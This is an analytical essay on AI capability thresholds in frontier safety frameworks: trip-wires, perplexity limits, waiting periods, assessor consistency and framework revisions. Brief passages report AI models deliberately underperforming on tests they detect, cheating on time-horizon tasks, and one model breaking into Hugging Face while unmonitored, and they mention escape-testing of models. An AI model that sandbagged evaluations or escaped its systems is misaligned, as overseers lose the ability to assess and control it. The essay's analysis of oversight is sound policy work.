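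The weakness is that small differences between experts multiply. If two experts differ by 47% on each of six probabilities, always in the same direction, their final estimates differ by a factor of ten (1.47⁶ ≈ 10). That is the gap between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30,000, even though the experts would seem to agree quite closely at each step. The estimate also leaves out any method of attack that nobody thought to include in the network, such as a phone call in a cloned voice.

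There is little evidence yet of how accurate such networks would be for AI. Jackson and colleagues list their contributions as a review of existing thresholds, the proposal itself and the phishing illustration, but not a comparison of forecasts with later attacks. They do point to successful uses of Bayesian networks in other kinds of risk management. They chose not to propose a definitive threshold, so a regulator who adopted their method would still have to set one.

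### Trip-wires

A trip-wire avoids the need to estimate a probability. It sets a low limit on something easy to measure, and crossing the limit means only that a full assessment must begin. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute this way, because a developer can measure it easily and forecast it early in development. Alder could know before training a model that it will cross a compute limit, and book its experts in time.

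Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is difficult to assess. Anthropic says in version 3.4 of its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it does not specify any there.

The distance between the trip-wire and the point of real danger is the safety margin. It has to cover everything that could go wrong before the experts finish. Suppose Alder believes that its models become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours. It measures the horizon every two months, a full assessment takes another two, and the horizons of its models double every four months. A model that is just below the wire at one measurement could therefore have a successor with twice the horizon by the time the experts report. The test might also understate the horizon by half, and users might later find ways to extend it by a factor of 1.5. The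 wire should then be at:

40 ÷ (2 × 2 × 1.5) ≈ 6.7 hours

If Alder measured every month and finished its assessments in a month, the first factor would fall from 2 to about 1.4, and Alder could set the wire at 9.4 hours. A developer that measures more often can set a higher wire and assess fewer harmless models.

This depends on knowing where danger begins. If it begins at 20 hours, the sixfold margin is halved. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its early sixfold scaling buffer, which its staff could not measure with confidence. But a rough guess is less of a problem for a trip-wire than for a final limit, because a developer who is unsure can lower the trip-wire and pay for more assessments.

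Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous and a full assessment costs $1 million per model. A low threshold for assessment flags all five dangerous models and 35 harmless ones, at a cost of $40 million. A higher threshold flags four dangerous models and ten harmless ones, at a cost of $14 million. The low threshold costs $26 million more and catches one more dangerous model, so it is worthwhile if missing that model would cause more than $26 million in expected harm. Severe harms easily meet this condition. If work must stop during each assessment, at a further cost of $20 million per model in lost time, the low threshold costs $546 million more than the higher one (26 × $21 million).

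False alarms may also lead staff to treat assessments as a formality, since seven of every eight assessments find nothing with the low wire. A developer could guard against this by occasionally including an older model that the experts already know to be dangerous, without telling the assessors which one it is.

Missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, because no expert ever examines the missed model. A small model trained on biological data might stay under a compute limit, and a model that can detect tests might deliberately do badly on a quick one. Using two different trip-wires, either of which triggers expert review, would help. If each misses 10% of dangerous models and the misses are independent, the pair misses only 1%. But if each also flags 30% of harmless models independently, the pair flags 51% of them (1 − 0.7²).

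### Arguments that outsiders judge

A full assessment still has to end in a decision, and under Anthropic's recommendations that decision depends on the quality of an argument. For known chemical and biological weapons, for example, a developer should argue that neither using the product nor stealing the model will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic lists the measures this will probably require, such as safeguards that users cannot reliably get around, but specifies no tests or scores.

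A developer's argument that its AI system is safe can change as models become more capable, whereas a fixed list of tests would need rewriting each time. To show that a system will not carry out serious sabotage inside a company, a developer might at first need only evidence that the system is incapable of it. Later, the developer would also need monitoring, limits on access and evidence that the system has no tendency to deceive.

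This approach does not define "strong". Suppose Alder argues that its model is safe because its filters work, its security will prevent theft and its own staff will not misuse the model. A reviewer who thinks each claim is 95% likely to be true could call all three well supported and accept the argument. Her colleague might multiply the probabilities, find only an 86% chance that all three claims are true if they are independent, and reject it. Anthropic thinks the best long-term answer is probably for third parties to decide whose arguments are adequate. This could happen through national regulation or, in the shorter run, through auditors or standards bodies under voluntary arrangements.

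For its own Risk Reports, Anthropic has written detailed rules for outside review, but calls the practice an experiment. Many of these rules are easy to check:

- Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.
- Anthropic shares each section with at least one reviewer, but may divide the sections among reviewers with different expertise. It may remove only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights.
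- The reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved may have no family, romantic or household ties to anyone there.
- The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

The reviewers then judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether Anthropic's redactions are justified. They must also publish any disagreement with the report's main claims. Confidentiality limits what they can reveal, but they can still criticise the company.

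This review process is compulsory only for significantly redacted reports on models above the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's own executives normally decide whether a model is above that threshold. If they wrongly place it below, no review is compulsory, and outsiders may never examine the judgement that most needs checking. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases, which partly closes this gap. The gap would be smaller still if Anthropic had to commission a review of any model that beat its predecessor by a set amount on an agreed test, because that requirement would not depend on the executives' view of the threshold.

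Another weakness is that the reviewers may finish more than a month after the executives approve the report. They have no veto, so a model could be in use for weeks before the public learns that they found the argument weak. Anthropic would like reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

The numerical threshold and the outside reviewer mainly improve the evidence, and Anthropic keeps control of the outcome. Even a bad review would not automatically stop the company, because the "strong argument" standard is only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic makes a firmer commitment for when it has, or will soon have, a model above the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument or no longer believed it had a significant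 lead.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed thresholds for the whole industry. OpenAI's proposal starts with a measurement of how well a model predicts a very large body of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI draw on abilities that a model gained by learning to make such predictions. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models on this measure.

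A model reads text in tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and have an L of 0, so lower scores are better. OpenAI calculated its scores on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table converts scores from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives the correct token.

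| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5; fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4; productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further new abilities, which OpenAI cannot yet name |

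A limit on perplexity would go out of date more slowly than a limit on training compute, because perplexity usually falls when researchers find a more efficient way to train.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the systems that monitor a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, OpenAI adopted the idea in a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They called perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for shared thresholds, and accepted that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

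They named no value. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the ceiling Pachocki wants. He also stresses that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, so a value would be hard to choose. The number would be exact, but choosing 0.72 over 0.69 would mean guessing about abilities no one has seen.

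### What perplexity leaves out

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists four problems with perplexity that Pachocki acknowledges. Developers use different test data, perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, it misses progress made after the initial training, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

Scores are hard to compare partly because models divide text differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total negative log-probability of 200 nats. One divides the file into 200 tokens and scores 1.00 per token, while the other divides it into 250 and scores 0.80. A limit of 0.90 would require stopping only the second. Dividing by bytes instead gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte.

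Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as reporting that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft used OpenAI's test data, with permission, and already divided text the same way OpenAI does. Suleyman expects other developers will need new test data and a measure in bits per byte. That data would have to be available to every developer but absent from their training sets, because contamination would lower the scores.

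A more serious gap is that a perplexity limit misses progress made after the initial training. Reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity. Thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. Developers who reached a limit could also keep improving their models by moving staff and computers to the later stages of training.

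Successive limits are hard to space because the floor, the lowest possible score, is unknown. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the error above the floor if the floor is 0.60, but only a fifth if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger jumps in ability, so equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps between them.

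OpenAI addresses these problems by also using other evaluations, but it has not explained how to combine them. Suppose the limits are a log-perplexity of 0.70 and a 50% success rate on a test of cyberattacks. A model that scores 0.72 and 60% crosses only the second, because lower perplexity indicates greater capability. Its developer must stop if crossing either limit is enough, but may continue if the model has to cross both, despite its result on the cyberattack test.

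Perplexity would be easier to defend as a trip-wire for a full assessment. Developers can measure it before they teach a model to reason or use tools, so a low limit could trigger the assessment early, and separate tests could catch the abilities it misses. A perplexity limit used as a condition for further progress needs a much stronger link to danger and someone to enforce it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's statement does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

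### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a clearer answer about enforcement but names no measurement of capability. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

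Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises a proposal under which a government agency or approved auditors would test models. The authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society, and could stop training or deployment when a model reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* also refers to "certain" capability thresholds without giving a figure. A regulator would therefore have to define these thresholds and, like the developers, choose between words and numbers.

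The only firm number is the length of a waiting period. After a large improvement in capability, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to make its successor more capable, and the regulator could extend the wait. This would give people time to study the model before it helped design the next one. If Alder trained a new model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would reduce the time it could use each model to improve the next from 120 days to 30.

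A 90-day wait is easy to measure, but someone must first judge whether an improvement was large enough to trigger it. If a regulator set the threshold at 20% on some index, Alder could release two models in turn, each 15% better than the last. The second would be 32% better than the starting model (1.15²), but neither would trigger a wait. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. It would then need an index that every developer accepted, and perplexity is one of the few proposed.

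Anthropic is already testing a 14-day delay before it uses a model that advances the frontier for research to make the next generation more capable. During that time, it can use the model for safety and security research once it has found the model safe for internal use. Two weeks is probably too short for a study like METR's review of the staff survey, but it may be enough to run automated tests and find obvious faults.

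Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It will wait longer if it considers the improvements insufficient in January. The date sets a minimum delay of six weeks, which Anthropic's judgement can extend but not shorten. A deadline by which training must begin would instead put safety staff under pressure to finish the improvements.

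Some critics want a firmer limit than either proposal. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying that the law must forbid AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban leaves less room for bargaining over safeguards, but to enforce it, officials would have to decide when a model had become too powerful, before anyone had lost control of it.

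## When each approach gives consistent decisions

Officials who enforced a ban, a perplexity limit or a waiting period would have to apply it to many models from several companies, and developers would object if similar models got different decisions. How often decisions would differ for similar models depends on the kind of threshold, how close the models are to it, and who applies it.

### Four kinds of consistency

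Consistency between assessors means that two teams with the same evidence about a model reach the same verdict. Consistency over time means that a team decides the same case the same way in April and July. Consistency between models means that a company treats two equally dangerous models alike, even if one is its flagship and the other a cheap spin-off. Consistency between companies means that the fictional developer Alder and its rivals all classify a given model the same way.

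A company can do well on the first three and badly on the last. The table applies the cyber thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected in January 2026 to a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws to one fifteenth but is useless to anyone less skilled.

| Developer | Whom or what the threshold covers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | Experts whose costs fall at least tenfold, among other cases | Over, if one of the listed cases is enough |
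| Amazon | A "moderately skilled actor" | Under |
| Microsoft, High | A "low- to medium-skilled actor" | Under |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled actors, or experts who gain "novel and effective strategies" | Over, if the attacks count as novel |
| Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA | No cyber threshold | None |

Under Microsoft's framework, this model could reach the Critical level without reaching the High level below it. Even if each company's staff applied their own framework perfectly, their verdicts would still differ.

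A decision can be consistent in all four ways and still be wrong. For example, if every company adopted the rule that no model is ever dangerous, all assessors would agree about every model in every year.

### A simple model of agreement

A little arithmetic shows how agreement depends on distance from the line. Say that a model's true ability lies *d* units above a threshold, and that one unit is the standard deviation of the error in a single assessment. For METR's time horizons, a unit is roughly a doubling, judging by the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance *p* that an assessment says "crossed" is the normal probability of *d*. Two independent assessments agree if both say "crossed" or both say "below":

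agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

One unit above the line, *p* is 84%, so two assessors agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Agreement falls to 50% exactly on the line.

Assessors applying a fixed line differ only in what they measure, but with a threshold in words they also differ on where the line is. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 unit and assessors' ideas of the line vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 units, the combined error is about 1.8 (√(1² + 1.5²)). A panel of five can average its members' ideas of the line, which reduces that part of the error to 0.67 (1.5 ÷ √5). But the panel works from one set of tests, so the measurement error stays at 1 and the combined error is about 1.2.

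| Distance from the line | Fixed line | Two single judges | Two panels of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 unit | 73% | 59% | 68% |
| 2 units | 96% | 77% | 91% |
| 3 units | Over 99% | 91% | 99% |

The fixed line does at least as well in every row, but this assumes that the proxy is accurate on average. Suppose instead that it understates ability by four units, perhaps because the test omits the skill that matters. A model two units above the line would then score, on average, two units below it. Two assessors would both say "below" about 96% of the time, so they would agree as often as before but nearly always be wrong.

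A much smaller fault in the proxy cancels the fixed line's advantage in accuracy. When a model is two units over the line, a single judge is right 87% of the time and a panel of five is right 95% of the time, provided the fault doesn't mislead them. The fixed line becomes less accurate than the panel once the proxy understates ability by about 0.3 units, and less accurate than the single judge at about 0.9 units.

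### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that the assessors are independent. If two assessors use the same test run to judge a model one unit above a fixed line, they share its error. They then agree every time instead of 73% of the time, but both are still wrong 16% of the time. When a company reports perfect agreement, the reason may only be that its assessors all read the same results.

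Judges at the same company also share errors. If half of the variance in where judges draw the line is common to everyone at their company, then at two units, panels of five from two companies agree 83% of the time instead of 91%. Larger panels hardly help, since even panels of unlimited size would agree only 84% of the time.

The bell curve also makes very large testing errors look almost impossible, but METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how METR scored cheating. A model that deliberately did badly on a test could cause an equally large error. The arithmetic also puts ability on a single scale, while most thresholds written in words combine several, such as how much help a model gives and to whom. Two judges who weigh these differently may disagree widely about a model that both consider an easy case.

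### What a fixed line needs

A bright-line threshold gives consistent and correct decisions only if the proxy it uses tracks the danger and continues to do so, everyone scores that proxy the same way, and most models score well above or below the threshold.

Training compute meets the last two conditions fairly well. If outsiders' estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5, a model trained with three times the legal limit is 2.7 typical errors over the limit on a log scale, and two analysts will agree more than 99% of the time that it exceeds the limit. Training compute fails the first condition because more efficient training steadily lowers the compute that a given ability requires.

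Tests of dangerous abilities are more directly related to harm, but they change more often. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance. It said its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also warned that predefined tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early.

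For frontier models, the hardest condition to meet is being far from the line. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a developer's best models would take about a year to go from two doublings below a line to two doublings above it, and every flagship released during that year would be a hard case. Fixed lines work best on old, small or very advanced models, but experts seldom disagree about those models either.

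### What judgement needs

Judges disagree less when they share definitions. If clearer wording cut the variation in where they place the line from 1.5 units to 0.5, two single judges would agree 93% of the time at two units. That is slightly better than two panels of five using the old wording, and it requires eight fewer people. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards that would supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". The thresholds that Jackson and colleagues compared show that the industry was far from having shared definitions at the start of that year.

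Recorded reasons serve as precedents. If Alder's assessors write down that "many" systems meant twelve in one case, later assessors can use the same number or explain why they chose another. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI documents its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now.

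Judges also have to be independent of the company, both financially and in how they form their judgements. A judge with no financial stake has less reason to favour the company, but she can still share its errors if she works from its draft. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, whom UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes as independent experts with the same access as employees. They would see far more than an outside reviewer, but after a year of meetings with the safety team, they might also adopt the team's view of what counts as severe harm.

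Assessors need feedback to find out that they were wrong. They get some in cybersecurity, because misuse tends to appear before it is catastrophic. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who, in early 2025, used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored Chinese group whose AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. An assessor who had thought at the start of the year that such models gave amateurs little help would have had to reconsider.

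OpenAI learned of its error by accident, when one of its models broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that the company was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now looks for such errors by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems. Nothing similar exists for biological weapons. Experts who wrongly judge a model safe in that area may see no evidence of their mistake for years and become more confident in their method.

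### When the developer judges its own product

Neither approach has dealt with the fact that the company selling a model usually decides how dangerous it is. The money at stake has grown. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at $2 trillion on the first day of trading and around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. Anthropic's chief executive helps decide whether each model is over a threshold, and has written that setbacks in launching models led to "costly delays".

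Investors do not always punish caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was postponing its next model. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay costs much less than finding that a finished model is too dangerous to sell.

In the agreement model, commercial pressure would act as a bias shared by all of a company's judges. If it led each of them to place the line one unit too high, a single judge would be right about a model two units over the correct line 71% of the time instead of 87%, and a panel of five would be right 80% of the time instead of 95%. Averaging reduces the effect of random differences between judges, but not of a bias they share. A fixed line resists this pressure during an assessment, but the developer still chooses the line, the test and often the scoring.

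Other industries give someone inside the company the job of resisting pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether twelve AI developers' frameworks include such roles. Only Anthropic's described an executive responsible for risk in any detail, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

### Rewriting the thresholds

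A company can also reach a different decision by changing its framework. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk". OpenAI's April 2025 framework removed the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational role, and allows the company to release a model rated High if it has sufficient safeguards.

The same revision removed persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, quotes the old Critical threshold, which covered content persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on certain beliefs. A model that persuasive would have been rated at the highest level in 2024, but a year later the framework would no longer have rated it for persuasion.

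The timing of a change to a safety standard matters as much as its content. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting models against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal one. It first put the standard into effect that same month. Anthropic reasoned, plausibly, that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of theft. But a company that relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it will struggle to show that it would have relaxed it anyway.

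Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that the company's model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final framework, which it published in August.

OpenAI handled a similar situation better. In its 2025 framework, it predicted that it would update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It began the rewrite while Astra's cyber level was still in doubt, but settled that level under the existing framework. If the new text had come first, outsiders could not have told whether the decision was due to the model's capabilities or the new wording.

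Some revisions are needed because the first wording left out a case nobody had thought of. In July 2026, Anthropic considered a case in which AI would dramatically speed up research while other obstacles slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic decided that this would not cross its threshold for automated research, which it wants to reserve for the start of rapid self-improvement. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

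Anthropic's board must approve such changes, and the company logs each one. But it may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so the rule can change while a model is being assessed. A developer could avoid most of the suspicion about a revision by classifying models under both the old and the new text for six months afterward. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing a separate policy on the speed of research.

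### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Two developers also reserve the right to respond to their competitors' actions. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another company has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other company.

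The last condition should prevent a race to the bottom. If safeguards were scored out of 100, and Alder's stood at 90 when a rival released an equally capable model at 70, Alder could drop to 71 but no further. A rival with the same clause could not lower its own safeguards in response, because it would have to stay above Alder.

This works only if both companies score safeguards the same way. If each overrates its own safeguards by five points, Alder can fall to 66 while believing it is at 71. The rival then falls to 62, and Alder to 58. The rise in overall risk may go unnoticed because each later step is small and each company thinks it is the more careful one.

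OpenAI's framework also allows the same result in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions don't apply to this judgement, so a rival's poorly safeguarded models could make OpenAI's own safeguards look adequate without any public announcement.

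Anthropic's commitments that depend on rivals mostly become stricter when rivals' safety improves. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with models above Anthropic's threshold for automated research can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed them, and delay its own models until it can. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay its models.

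Anthropic's promise to match its competitors does not apply if even one of them fails to provide the required evidence. If five competitors are each 80% likely to provide it, independently of one another, the chance that all of them do is 33% (0.8⁵). Anthropic's other promise to delay applies only when it has a clear lead. In a close race where one competitor does not provide the evidence, neither promise applies, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

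Whether such clauses are inconsistent depends on which cases count as alike. Two identical models released a year apart may get different safeguards because a rival released an unprotected model in between. That is inconsistent if safeguards should depend on how dangerous the model itself is, but not if they should depend on how much danger the release adds to the world, since an attacker who already has an unprotected model gains little from another. The argument about added danger is sound for a single release but weaker if every company uses it, because each can point to the others and nobody is responsible for the total.

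Amodei believes competition can also raise standards. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but suspects that candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also considers Anthropic's own standard far too low. If he is right, companies that copied it would become consistent but still not be safe.

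### Measuring each model against the last

Comparing a model with its predecessor is quick, and two assessors will often agree about a small difference. But small gains add up, as in the waiting-period example. Suppose Alder starts two units below a threshold, gains half a unit with every release, and orders a full assessment only when a model is at least one unit better than its predecessor. The eighth release is two units above the threshold, but no release has triggered a full assessment. Testing the eighth release directly against the threshold would have caught it 98% of the time.

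Adding up the measured gains does not reliably solve the problem, because the errors add up too. If Alder's tests change so often that it has to compare each new model with the previous one separately, with an error of one unit each time, the error in the total after eight releases is 2.8 units (√8). The eighth model would then appear to be under the line 24% of the time, compared with 2% for the direct test.

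OpenAI and Anthropic both use comparisons of this kind to decide how much work a model needs. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model below its High capability threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. Anthropic's rule is safer because the reference point changes only when it publishes an analysis, so small gains eventually add up to a significant one. However, system cards count as analyses, and Anthropic publishes one with each major release, so the reference point usually changes with each one.

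Anthropic's Risk Reports provide a better check. Anthropic must use them to assess the absolute risk that remains for each threat, and to disclose when that risk is significant even if its models add little to the risk competitors already pose. Alder could add a similar check to its tests by keeping one old model as a permanent reference and running it through every new test.

### How twelve frameworks scored

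Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of what the companies have promised. They scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Wording affected the score, so "we may consider" earned less than "we will". The criteria cover four areas. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more then reviewed all 780 scores. The table shows some of the results.

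| Developer | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
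| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median score, so most companies could improve by adopting commitments that others have already made. Even with the best commitments combined, risk analysis is the weakest area. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide or to tell afterwards whether it did what it promised.

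The scores are expert judgements, and the ranking is less certain than the percentages make it look. The four areas count equally. If governance were left out, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and Meta and Google DeepMind would tie at 23%. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, also gives Google DeepMind 20% but gives Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues say the gap arises because they read only the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also considers research and published test results. The scorers discussed their differences until few remained. This probably improved the scores, but there is no record of how much two people working separately would have disagreed. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

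A high score does not show that a framework works. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments existed, so a company could score well for defining thresholds even if it had set them much too high. They also could not check whether companies kept their promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The scores are also partly out of date, since they cover a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

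California can now fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. What counts as a violation is still unclear, and a company that has written only that it "may" pause development has promised almost nothing a court could enforce. So the law gives developers a reason to prefer the discretionary wording to which Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores.
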